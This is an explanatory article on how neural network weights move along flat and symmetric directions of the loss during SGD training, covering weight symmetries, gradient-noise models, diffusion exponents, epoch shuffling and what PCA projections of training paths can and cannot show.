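# How neural network weights move along flat and symmetric directions of the loss

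## What are flat and symmetric directions of a loss?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. For any setting of the weights, the loss is the network's average error on a set of training examples, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce it. A flat direction of the loss is a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same, or nearly the same. Trained networks have a great many flat directions. Some result from the network's design and exist for any data, while others exist because the training examples don't fully determine the network's behaviour.

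The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way by subtracting the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples instead. The difference between the batch gradient and the gradient on all the data is the gradient noise. It averages out over many batches but is rarely zero on any one of them. Theorists often study gradient flow, an idealised process with no noise and infinitely small steps. The weights then move continuously downhill according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss.

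The gradient is zero at both sharp and flat minima. They differ in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, so at a minimum a large eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means the direction is flat. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews many experiments on trained networks in which most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are far from the rest.

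### A network with two weights

Take the network y = w₂·w₁·x, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and let the target be y = x. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute exactly the same function, and so do all the points between them on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Researchers call such a connected set of equally good settings a solution manifold. (This little network has two of them, since (−1, −1) also works but no path of solutions leads there from (1, 1).)

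If the inputs have a mean square of one, the loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) works this model out in full. On the curve of solutions, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along the curve and an eigenvalue of w₁² + w₂² across it. The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½). Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle stably only where the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. It can therefore settle at (1, 1) with a learning rate up to 1, but at (2, ½) only with a learning rate up to about 0.47, even though the two networks produce identical outputs.

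The word "direction" is a little loose here, because the flat path bends. On the straight line tangent to the path at (1, 1), the loss is only 0.00005 at (1.1, 0.9), but it reaches ½ at (2, 0), where the product of the two weights is zero.

Equal-function curves also pass through weights that do not minimize the loss. All points with w₁w₂ = 2 compute y = 2x and have the same loss of ½. Away from a minimum, however, the Hessian can miss flat directions. At (2, 1), the curvature along the tangent of that curve is −0.8, although the loss is constant along the curve itself, because the curve's bend offsets the negative curvature. Arjevani proves that every flat direction at a local minimum gives a zero eigenvalue, so checking for zero eigenvalues misses no flat directions there.

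### Same function, or same answers on the training data

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) strictly defines a symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, whatever the weights are. A symmetric direction is a flat direction along which such a transformation moves the weights. The two-weight network has one at every point except (0, 0).

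A flat direction can also be data-dependent, meaning that it exists because of the training data. Suppose a network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The loss then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The same change does alter the network's output on the input (1, −1). Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, put directions that are flat for any data at one end of a scale and data-dependent ones at the other. Between them are cases such as changes that preserve only the expected loss over a distribution of data. Terms vary. Arjevani uses "orbit" and "transverse" for flat directions, and *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "contingent" for symmetries that preserve the features a task has already imposed but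 may alter the rest of the function.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) derives the expected number of data-dependent directions by counting equations. Fitting one training example exactly puts one condition on the weights, which normally removes one dimension. With n weights and d examples, where n > d, the weight settings with zero loss, if any exist, therefore form a manifold of n − d dimensions. At these settings, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues. The theorem holds "generically", meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. If each example has several outputs, each output counts as a condition, as *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) also states.

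A network that reads images of 28 × 28 pixels, with one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs, has 79,510 weights, including the constant terms, or biases. Fitting 5,000 images exactly imposes 50,000 conditions, which leaves 29,510 flat dimensions. With 60,000 images there are far more conditions than weights, so the count no longer predicts any flat dimensions. It therefore can't explain why, as Arjevani reports, many eigenvalues remain near zero even when the examples far outnumber the weights. Cooper's result also requires a smooth network and a loss that reaches zero, so it is more useful as evidence that a network can have many flat directions than as a way to count them in a particular network.

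Many local accidents add to the supply. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists several for networks built from ReLU units, where a ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

- A unit that never switches on for any training example contributes nothing, so its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights can change too until the unit wakes up.
- Units that are on for every example act as linear units, with all the extra freedom that linear layers have.
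- If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights are free.
- If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

The first two items depend on the data. The last two keep the output the same on every input, but only at special points in weight space, so they are local freedoms rather than strict symmetries.

### The common symmetries

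Symmetries in the strict sense are there wherever the weights happen to stand. The survey by Zhao and colleagues catalogues them by network component. The main ones are these:

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change of the weights | Kind | Equivalent settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | input weights w, bias b and output weights a of a ReLU unit | (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), α > 0 | continuous | unbounded curve |
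| Scale invariance | weights w before a normalization layer | w → αw, α > 0 | continuous | unbounded ray |
| Matrix factors | two linear layers in a row | (W₂, W₁) → (W₂G⁻¹, GW₁), G invertible | continuous | unbounded; closed if G is a rotation |
| Permutation | hidden units of one layer | (W₂, W₁) → (W₂Pᵀ, PW₁), P a reordering | discrete | separate points |

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. The two factors cancel because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this rule with the bias included. The two-weight network is the same case without the ReLU.

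A normalization layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the weights that feed the layer, and the bias if there is one, changes only the length of the weight vector. The layer's inputs and their standard deviation both double, so its output stays the same.

Inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between two linear layers leaves their product unchanged, since W₂G⁻¹·GW₁ = W₂W₁. Few practical networks stack linear layers directly, but the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has an equivalent symmetry. Each attention head scores how strongly one position in a text should draw on another by multiplying the input by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K and taking products of the results. The score depends on Q and K only through QKᵀ. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to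 Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that replacing Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ therefore leaves the score unchanged for any invertible M. For a head of width 64, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free parameters, and rotations account for 2,016 of them.

Permutation is the simplest of the four. The hidden units of a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the sum that the next layer receives. Attention heads can be swapped in the same way. The survey also lists smaller cases, including flipping the sign of units with the tanh activation function and adding the same constant to every score in a final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

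The orbit of a point is the set of all weight settings that a symmetry can reach from it. For continuous symmetries, the orbit is a curve or surface along which one can move in arbitrarily small steps. Rescaling and scale orbits extend to infinity, because α can grow indefinitely without changing the loss. Rotations keep the overall size of each matrix fixed, so their orbits are bounded and close up on themselves. A permutation gives no direction to move along, because a partial swap usually produces a different function with a different loss.

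In a hidden layer of h ReLU units, each unit has its own α, so there are h independent rescalings, and the units can be ordered in h! ways. If the 100-unit network above uses ReLUs, it has 100 rescaling dimensions and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ permuted copies. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) names permutations and rescalings as sources of equivalent minima and nearly flat directions. The permutations produce the copies, and the rescalings produce the flat directions. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies ReLU networks whose output weights are all fixed at one, which removes the rescalings and leaves the permutations. The networks are trained to imitate a target network of the same form with n units. A network that also has n units has exactly n! isolated global minima. If it has more units than the target,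 the minima join into a continuous manifold, because several units can together compute what one target unit computes.

Whether a symmetry is discrete or continuous also depends on what is between the layers. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) points out that the matrix symmetry includes permutations, sign flips and rescalings as special cases, since all of them are invertible matrices. Between linear layers, a gradual rotation can move three units into one another's places without changing the function along the way. With ReLUs between the layers, the intermediate rotations change the function, so the reorderings become separate points.

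The catalogue is incomplete. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under known conditions, two weight settings compute the same function only if they differ by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the special places in the list above are examples of how they arise. The catalogue also accounts for only a small part of the flatness in the Hessian. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers of width h, Arjevani counts 2h rescaling directions, while the number of flat directions that no weight symmetry explains grows with the square of h.

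### Why the gradient never points along a symmetry

Let Q_ρ be a continuous symmetry with a dial ρ, such that ρ = 0 leaves the weights alone, and let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss on a single training example z. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, need two lines:

ℓ(Q_ρ(θ), z) = ℓ(θ, z) for every ρ,

so, differentiating at ρ = 0, ∇ℓ(θ, z) · J(θ) = 0, where J(θ) = dQ_ρ(θ)/dρ at ρ = 0.

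The vector J(θ) is the tangent of the orbit, the way the weights start to move when one turns the dial. The second line puts the gradient at a right angle to it. In the two-weight network the gradient on an example x is x²(w₁w₂ − 1)·(w₂, w₁) and the tangent is (w₁, −w₂), and their product is zero whatever x is. For weights before a normalization layer the tangent is the weight vector itself, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, had derived the same right angle for the loss as a whole, together with a matching constraint on the Hessian. (With batch normalization, which takes its mean and standard deviation over a batch, "example" in this argument has to mean a whole batch.)

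The proof uses only the loss, not the output, so it also covers a case that the survey describes in self-supervised learning, where the loss may depend only on how the outputs for different inputs align with each other. Rotating all the outputs together then changes the function but not the loss, and the gradient stays perpendicular to the symmetric direction. Each training example's gradient is also perpendicular to a data-dependent flat direction, provided the output stays exactly the same on every training example. This does not hold for the gradient on a new example, or for the gradients on single examples where only the average loss is flat because some losses rise while others fall.

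If every single-example gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, then so are the average over any batch, the average over all the data, and the difference between the two, which is the gradient noise. The noise in SGD therefore has no component along a symmetric direction. Under gradient flow, each continuous symmetry in the table keeps some quantity exactly constant throughout training. In the two-weight network, this quantity is w₁² − w₂². It is 0 at (1, 1) and 3.75 at (2, ½), so gradient flow cannot connect the two points.

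Real training moves weights along symmetric directions, although by this reasoning neither noise nor the slope of the loss could do so, and a network at (2, ½) could never reach (1, 1). *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) traces this discrepancy to the fact that a symmetric loss does not guarantee a symmetric learning process.

### How to measure movement

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) measures how far the weights of a trained network move when training resumes. It records the squared displacement ‖θ_k − θ*‖² from the trained weights θ* after k steps, which is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The mean-squared displacement is the average of this quantity over repeated runs or over many starting times. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (Chen, Qu and Gong, 2020) averages over starting times within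 one run because the unaveraged curves were too noisy to use.

The mean-squared distance travelled in k steps is often proportional to a power of k, kᶜ, where c is called the diffusion exponent. In a random walk, independent steps of length s partly cancel, so the mean-squared distance is ks² and c = 1. If the steps all point the same way, the squared distance is k²s² and c = 2. Diffusion with any exponent other than 1 is called anomalous. It is subdiffusion if c is below 1 and superdiffusion if c is between 1 and 2. Some papers, such as *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), fit the distance instead of its square, which gives an ordinary random walk an exponent of 0.5.

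The exponent sums over all directions, flat and steep, so it doesn't show which of them the weights took. A random walk with a slow steady push gives a squared distance of the form Ak + Bk². A straight line fitted to that on logarithmic axes will give an exponent between 1 and 2, even though the motion is only a random walk plus drift. Weights confined to a closed orbit, such as a rotation, eventually stop getting farther from their starting point, and the exponent then falls towards zero while they keep moving as fast as before.

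The word "drift" means different things in different fields. In physics it means directed motion, while diffusion is random spreading. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* uses the terms this way when it divides SGD into an early drift phase dominated by the gradient and a later diffusion phase dominated by noise. In biology, genetic drift is random change in a population's genetic make-up that selection does not cause. It lets populations wander across neutral networks, which are sets of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations. Neuroscientists use "representational drift" for changes in patterns of activity over time while performance on the task stays the same, whether or not those changes have a direction. "Noise-induced flow" is a clearer name for the steady movement one way along a flat direction that gradient noise and finite steps together produce.

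## Do weights keep moving after the loss has stopped falling?

Weights have kept moving after the loss stopped falling in every experiment that has followed a network that far. Step length settles at a roughly constant value, and the distance from any earlier position keeps growing for thousands of steps. It is harder to tell whether the weights are moving along flat directions, because weights that only jitter in steep directions and move slowly along shallow ones also get farther from where they were.

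### Distance over time

The earliest of these measurements covers the start of training. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) measured how far a network's weights move from their initial values and found that the distance grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, as Kunin and colleagues recount in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. This growth is so slow that steps 1,000 to 10,000 add no more distance than steps 100 to 1,000. But the loss is still falling at that stage, so the result is only weak evidence about how the weights of a fully trained network move.

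Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) compared neural networks with glasses, whose atoms rearrange more and more slowly as the glass ages. They trained networks for some waiting time and measured how far the weights moved afterward. This displacement went through distinct phases and depended on the waiting time.

Chen and colleagues measured the diffusion exponent in such phases, fitting it in windows of 1,000 steps. They trained a ResNet-14, an image network with 14 layers, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset for 500 epochs (passes through the data), or about 24,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,024. Until about step 21,000, the weights spread faster than a random walk at all but the shortest time lags. After that, they spread slower than a random walk, with a fitted exponent of 0.78, and they still did so in a run of 5,000 epochs. Networks with other depths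 and batch sizes went through the same sequence. With learning rates below 0.05, the slow phase did not begin within 500 epochs.

These labels need some qualification. With a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent in the first 5,000 steps was 2, as in steady motion, so some of the early "superdiffusion" is probably just the network still descending. In the late phase, the local slope of the curve rose above 1 at lags longer than 532 steps, so the 0.78 mainly describes shorter lags. Chen and colleagues also compared the loss at pairs of points on the path. Late in training, the typical difference was about the same however far apart the points were, which suggests that the extra distance built up in directions that hardly affect the loss.

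Kunin and colleagues took five standard image networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and resumed training for 10 epochs (about 50,000 steps with batches of 256) with the settings from the end of the original runs. The squared length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting weights grew throughout, roughly as a power of the number of steps. Earlier work had reported constant speed only for weights just before a normalization layer. In these runs, the speed was nearly constant for all the weights together, even in the one network without normalization layers.

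For language models, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly released models. They measured squared distances in weight space between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of a 143,000-step run. They also computed the probability that each checkpoint assigns to 10,000 fixed texts and used these to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both quantities grew as powers of the number of steps:

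| Model size (weights) | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

With these exponents, taking ten times as many steps multiplies the squared distance between weights by 7 to 13, but the KL divergence between outputs by only 1.4 to 2.1. For small changes, KL divergence is also a squared distance between weights, but one that counts directions more when they affect the outputs more. The two exponents would be equal if the weights kept moving in the same mix of directions. The difference suggests that movement stays confined in the directions that affect the outputs and builds up in the others.

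Kishino and colleagues attribute the gap to "folding", in which many weight settings produce the same outputs because hidden units can be permuted. Permutations alone seem a weak explanation, since they give the weights no direction to move along. Ordinary flat and nearly flat directions would produce the same gap. The evidence is also limited, because each fit uses about ten checkpoints and the models had not finished training. Their outputs were still changing too. Late checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte of text, compared with about 0.1 between finished 410-million-weight models trained from different random seeds.

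### Weights as a particle with momentum

Kunin and colleagues explain the exponents by treating the weights as a particle that random forces push around in a bowl. Their networks train with momentum, which means that each step carries over a fraction β of the previous velocity v. They also use weight decay, a pull of strength λ that shrinks every weight towards zero. With g for the gradient, the update is

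v_{k+1} = βv_k − g(θ_k) − λθ_k, and θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηv_{k+1}.

The next move is to replace the separate steps with continuous motion while keeping the first correction for their finite size. This gives a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that collides with the molecules of a fluid:

½η(1 + β)·θ″ + (1 − β)·θ′ + λθ = −g(θ) + random force.

Here θ′ is the velocity and θ″ is the acceleration. The factor ½η(1 + β) acts as the particle's mass, and 1 − β is the friction. The random force is the gradient noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size S.

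Two assumptions make the equation solvable. The first is that the loss near the end of training is a quadratic bowl with a fixed Hessian H. The second is that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to that Hessian, Σ = σ²H, so noise is strong in steep directions and weak in shallow ones. Kunin and colleagues derive the second assumption for linear regression with random label errors, but for neural networks it is an empirical rule of thumb. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review several tests of it. One group found a close match between the covariance and the Hessian in a convolutional image network and a reasonably good one in a transformer, while another found the two matrices similar in shape but not equal.

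Each eigenvector of the Hessian now behaves like a separate spring with friction, and the weights settle into steady random motion. The mean squared length of a step is then

η²σ²·tr(H) / (S(1 − β²)),

where tr(H) is the sum of all the curvatures. Doubling the learning rate should quadruple the squared step length, and doubling the batch size should halve it. Kunin and colleagues estimated the unknown product σ²·tr(H) from a single run of a ResNet-18. They then predicted the speed in further two-epoch runs with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and momentum from 0.8 to 0.99. The predictions matched the measurements.

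The fit is impressive, but it doesn't tell us whether there is noise in flat directions. Momentum adds up recent noise terms scaled by 1, β, β² and so on, and the variance of that sum is the noise variance divided by 1 − β², whatever direction the noise points in. With a small learning rate, the same formula would therefore hold for any fixed noise, with the total noise variance in place of σ²·tr(H). The experiment measured only the total, so it confirms that the total stays constant when the settings change.

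The total distance depends on how the steps line up. The displacement after t steps is the sum of t steps, and squaring a sum gives the squares of the individual steps plus a cross term for every pair. In the model the result is

η²σ² / (S(1 − β²)) · [ t·tr(H) + 2t·Σ_k (1 − k/t)·Σ_i h_i·C_i(k) ].

The h_i are the Hessian's eigenvalues, and C_i(k) is the correlation between two velocities k steps apart in direction i. If the velocities are uncorrelated, only the first term remains, and the weights follow an ordinary random walk. Lasting positive correlations push the exponent towards 2. Negative correlations mean that the weights keep turning back, which pushes the exponent below 1.

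Whether a direction swings back and forth depends on its damping ratio,

ζ_i = (1 − β) / √(2η(1 + β)(h_i + λ)).

Below 1, the weights oscillate in that direction, while above 1 there is enough friction for them to return without oscillating. At the default ResNet-18 settings, a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9, the weights oscillate in directions with curvature above about 26. A learning rate ten times larger lowers this threshold to 2.6, so they oscillate in many more directions. This explains a finding that Kunin and colleagues call contrary to intuition: larger learning rates gave lower exponents, and in this sense slower travel over long distances. The finding applies only to the exponent. In the same model, the squared distance in each curved direction levels off at about ησ²/(S(1 − β)), which is proportional to the learning rate. A larger learning rate therefore takes the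 weights farther in the end, although the growth flattens sooner.

The theory explains exponents above 1 less well. Kunin and colleagues attribute them to directions with strong friction, where they expect velocities to stay positively correlated over long lags. But their expression for C_i(k) eventually turns negative as the lag grows, even with strong friction, and its sum over all lags is zero, as it must be if the weights stay confined. At the default settings, a direction with curvature 0.02 has positive correlations for about 80 steps, so a fit over 10,000 steps should give an exponent of about 1 or less. Values above 1 must have another cause, such as a steady movement of the weights that was still under way when the measurement began.

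There are other signs of such movement. In the ResNet-18, the fitted exponent rose as the trajectory got longer, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that the distance may be a sum of several powers, with the highest dominating later. The exponent also rose and fell irregularly as the batch size changed. In the model, batch size only multiplies the whole formula above, so it can't change the exponent.

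### How much of this needs flat directions?

If the noise is proportional to the Hessian, it doesn't move the weights along flat directions. Every term in the speed and distance formulas has a factor h_i, so a direction with zero curvature contributes nothing to either. Only weight decay still acts there, and it shrinks the weights steadily instead of spreading them. Kunin and colleagues restrict their analysis to directions with nonzero curvature because the Hessian and the noise vanish in the same places. The best-known theory of why trained weights keep moving therefore covers only movement in curved directions.

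Weights can keep getting farther away for 50,000 steps even in a bowl-shaped loss, because shallow directions take a very long time to confine them. In the model, the relaxation time of a direction with curvature h and strong friction is about (1 − β)/(ηh) steps. Before that, the weights do an ordinary random walk in this direction; afterwards, they hover at a fixed typical distance. At the ResNet settings, the relaxation time is 1,000 steps for a curvature of 1 and 50,000 steps, the full length of the experiment, for a curvature of 0.02, so any shallower direction would have looked flat throughout.

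At any moment, the steeper directions have stopped adding distance, while the weights are still spreading along the shallower ones. The fitted exponent reflects how many directions there are at each level of curvature. If a network has many weakly curved directions, they stop adding distance one after another, so the total distance can roughly follow a power law for a long time even if no direction is exactly flat.

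Researchers have directly measured how weights move along individual directions mainly where the loss is steep. Kunin and colleagues followed the ResNet-18 along its steepest and thirtieth-steepest directions, which are both far from flat and differ in curvature by a factor of about six. The weights spread equally far in both, as the theory requires when noise and curvature are proportional. Noise pushes the weights harder in steeper directions, but the loss also pulls them back harder, and the two effects cancel.

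### Variance along single directions

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, also measured the flat end of the range, using networks small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. One network, with 386 weights, classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The other was a miniature language model with 960 weights, trained on Shakespeare's text to shift each character by one place in the alphabet. They trained each network, refined it with gradients on all the data, and then started many independent SGD runs from that point (1,000 for the digit network). Steady movement shared by all the runs does not affect the variance across them, so the variance measures only random spreading.

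Most eigenvalues were close to zero in both networks, and some were slightly negative. The largest was about 6 in the digit network and 217 in the language model. The variance rose briefly and levelled off in steep directions, but kept growing until the runs ended in directions with near-zero eigenvalues.

The theory behind the measurement avoids continuous time. Ignashin and colleagues start from the actual SGD step and describe the weights as moving without any outside force in a loss landscape that changes with each batch. For a direction with curvature h, the variance after n steps is approximately

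ηγ(h + ε)·[1 − (1 − 2ηh + η²q)ⁿ] / (2h − ηq),

where q is the mean square of the curvature on single batches, γ sets the strength of the noise, and ε is a small constant. In a steep direction this levels off at about ½ηγ, whatever the curvature. That agrees with Kunin and colleagues' theory without momentum. In a nearly flat direction it grows in proportion to the number of steps, as γη²n(h + ε).

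In the last expression, if h and ε are both zero, the variance is zero after any number of steps. The formula therefore gives diffusion in an exactly flat direction only because of ε, which Ignashin and colleagues don't derive. They add it because the measured noise is nearly proportional to curvature, some eigenvalues are slightly negative, and a variance can't be negative. For small positive curvature, the variance grows steadily without ε until about 1/(2ηh) steps have passed. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a run of 1,000 steps, it grows throughout the run for any positive curvature below about 0.5.

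The measured growth doesn't depend on ε, but it does need an explanation, and a more basic form of the result, without γ and ε, offers one. In this form, the variance in a flat direction is η²nd, where d is the variance of the batch gradient in that direction. The constant ε stands for whatever noise remains where the curvature of the average loss vanishes. Symmetric directions have no such noise, so d is zero there. If a direction is flat only on average, the gradient differs between batches and d is above zero. The digit network has far fewer weights than training images, so its near-zero eigenvectors are probably mostly directions that are flat only on average, or weakly curved. The experiments are good evidence that weights spread randomly in nearly flat directions, but they don't show whether weights spread along symmetries.

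A larger test doesn't settle the question either. Ignashin and colleagues trained a language model with 6.6 million weights on Wikipedia text and followed 50 runs along its 20 steepest directions, with curvatures between about 46 and 56. The variance levelled off at nearly the same value in all 20 directions, and this value rose roughly in line with the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the standard Langevin formula underestimated it by about 23% because the formula leaves out an effect of finite steps. Computing the flat directions of a model this size was not feasible, and the Hessian at their reference point still had negative eigenvalues.

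### Less variance in flatter directions

A well-known result seems to contradict this. Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu (2021) tracked the weights of several image networks late in training and found that they varied less in flatter directions. One would expect them to vary more there, because a flatter loss pulls them back less strongly. Feng and Tu called this pattern an inverse variance-flatness relation and described it as a power law between curvature and variance. If it holds down to zero curvature, the weights vary least in flat directions.

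Ignashin and colleagues attribute the relation to the limited length of the run. Directions with weak curvature also have weak noise, so in a run of fixed length the weights have not yet spread as far along them as along steep directions. Their formula gives a variance proportional to h at this stage. On this reading, the relation would disappear in a long enough run, because the variance approaches the same plateau in all curved directions.

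Kühn and Rosenow give a reason why it might never disappear. Most training programs shuffle the data and then use every example exactly once per epoch. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the gradient on all the data, so the noise over the epoch adds up to exactly zero. A kick in one direction makes later kicks in the opposite direction more likely. For M batches per epoch, the covariance between the noise at two steps h steps apart is

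−C·(M − h) / (M(M − 1)), for h from 1 to M,

where C is the covariance of the noise at a single step. (The h here counts steps; it is not a curvature.) Each of these correlations is tiny, but there are enough of them to cancel the noise completely. Kühn and Rosenow checked the formula over 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps, and it fitted closely.

Consider a perfectly flat direction with fixed noise and no momentum. If a single kick has mean square s², the mean squared displacement after k steps of an M-step epoch is s²k(M − k)/(M − 1). This peaks halfway through the epoch and falls back to zero at the end. The weights therefore return to where they started every epoch, and there is no long-range diffusion.

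If a curved direction relaxes within much less than an epoch, the effect of each kick decays before the opposite kick arrives, and the weight variance is the same as for independent noise. If it relaxes more slowly, the kicks cancel before their effects decay, and the variance is proportional to the curvature. Kühn and Rosenow describe both cases using a correlation time, the time over which successive steps remain related. It is the shorter of the direction's relaxation time and roughly one epoch. Multiplying it by the velocity variance, which grows with curvature, gives the weight variance up to a constant factor.

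A test on LeNet, a small image network, covered the 5,000 directions with the largest curvature. Accounting for the cancellation reduced the predicted fluctuation of the loss by 62% compared with a theory that assumes equal variance in all directions. Ignashin and colleagues drew each batch independently in their main experiments, but also tried shuffled epochs on their digit network. Shuffling sharply reduced the variance across runs, while the average path stayed close to the one with independent batches. Their main result, steady growth in flat directions, therefore depends on independent sampling, which most practitioners don't use.

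It also makes the ImageNet measurements harder to explain. At the ResNet settings used by Kunin and colleagues, the crossover between the two groups should lie at a curvature of roughly 0.2, where the relaxation time equals one epoch of 5,000 steps. If noise cancels in all directions with lower curvature, the distance should level off after about an epoch, yet it kept growing for ten. The noise may not cancel perfectly, because image training usually crops and flips pictures at random, so the same picture gives a different gradient each time. The cancellation is also less exact because the weights move during the epoch. Some of the growth may instead be steady movement, which shuffling does not suppress.

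Language models differ because they see much of their data only about once. If a run of 143,000 steps is a single pass, the cancellation removes only about 7% of the squared displacement over a window of 10,000 steps. Such weak cancellation should produce near-random-walk exponents like those of the Pythia models, although an exponent near 1 could have other causes.

### Large jumps

All the theories above assume that gradient noise has finite variance, and Kunin and colleagues also assume that it is normally distributed. Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) disputed this. They reported that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning very large values occur far more often than in a normal distribution, and modelled SGD as a process with occasional long jumps. Such jumps would spread the weights faster than a random walk would and help them leave narrow minima. Later work, which Chen and colleagues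 summarize, found noise that looked normal early in training but whose distribution changed over time, so no single distribution seems to fit a whole run.

Chen and colleagues fitted the batch gradients, not the noise, with a family of distributions whose stability parameter is 2 for the normal distribution and lower for heavier tails. For the ResNet-14, the parameter was 1.09 in the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 in the last 1,000. The normal distribution fitted much worse. But the fit pools many weights whose gradients differ greatly in size, and a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions also has heavy tails. A parameter below 2 also implies infinite variance, which is impossible here because a finite dataset has only finitely many possible batches.

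Their own explanation for the early fast spreading is that the loss landscape is rough at many scales, like a fractal. In a two-dimensional toy landscape of this kind, normally distributed noise alone produced fast spreading followed by slow spreading. The heavy tails seem to matter little in the late phase. In the last 1,000 steps, the ResNet-14's gradients were still far from normally distributed, yet its weights spread more slowly than a random walk. Independent heavy-tailed steps would make the weights spread faster than a random walk, so the correlations between steps must matter more than the size of the largest steps.

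### What projections hide

Researchers often plot training paths using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions that contain most of the variation in a set of points. These plots usually show a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a pure random walk looks the same, so the arc does not show that training follows a simple, low-dimensional route.

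In a long random walk through a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component has about 60% and the first twelve have about 95%, even though the walk favors no direction. The walk's position along each component follows a cosine wave over time, so plotting one component against another gives smooth loops called Lissajous curves. This was checked with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

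They also analysed a random walk that starts at the bottom of a bowl. The walk first spreads as if the ground were flat. Once it reaches the distance where the pull towards the centre balances the spreading, it wanders around a sphere of that radius and, in very many dimensions, almost never returns to the centre. When the bowl is steeper in some directions than others, the shallow directions come to dominate the projection, because the walk keeps spreading along them after it has stopped spreading along the steep ones. A projection of a network's moving weights therefore mostly shows the shallow directions, whether or not any of them is exactly flat.

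Feng and Tu measured variances along the principal components of the weights' path. These directions depend on how much the weights happened to move along them during the run, and any single run is short compared with the relaxation times of shallow directions. Kühn and Rosenow found that this produces serious artefacts and instead used the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which do not depend on the path. They still found less variance in the flatter directions of the subspace they examined. The relation between flatness and variance therefore seems real, but the exact power law from Feng and Tu's measurement is doubtful, and nobody in this line of work has shown that the relation extends to zero curvature.

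Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights during training of a linear model, a small digit classifier and ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million weights. By the middle of training, the linear model's path looked like a random walk in a bowl. The ResNet's path looked like a random walk with a strong steady component, because its first principal component held more of the variance than a pure random walk allows, especially at the end of training. The network may still have been learning. But a steady component would also raise the fitted exponent on longer paths, an increase that Kunin and colleagues observed in their fully trained ResNet-18, and random kicks in a quadratic bowl can't sustain such a component. Noise-induced flow could, but it needs a valley that bends or changes steepness along its length, features that a quadratic bowl lacks.

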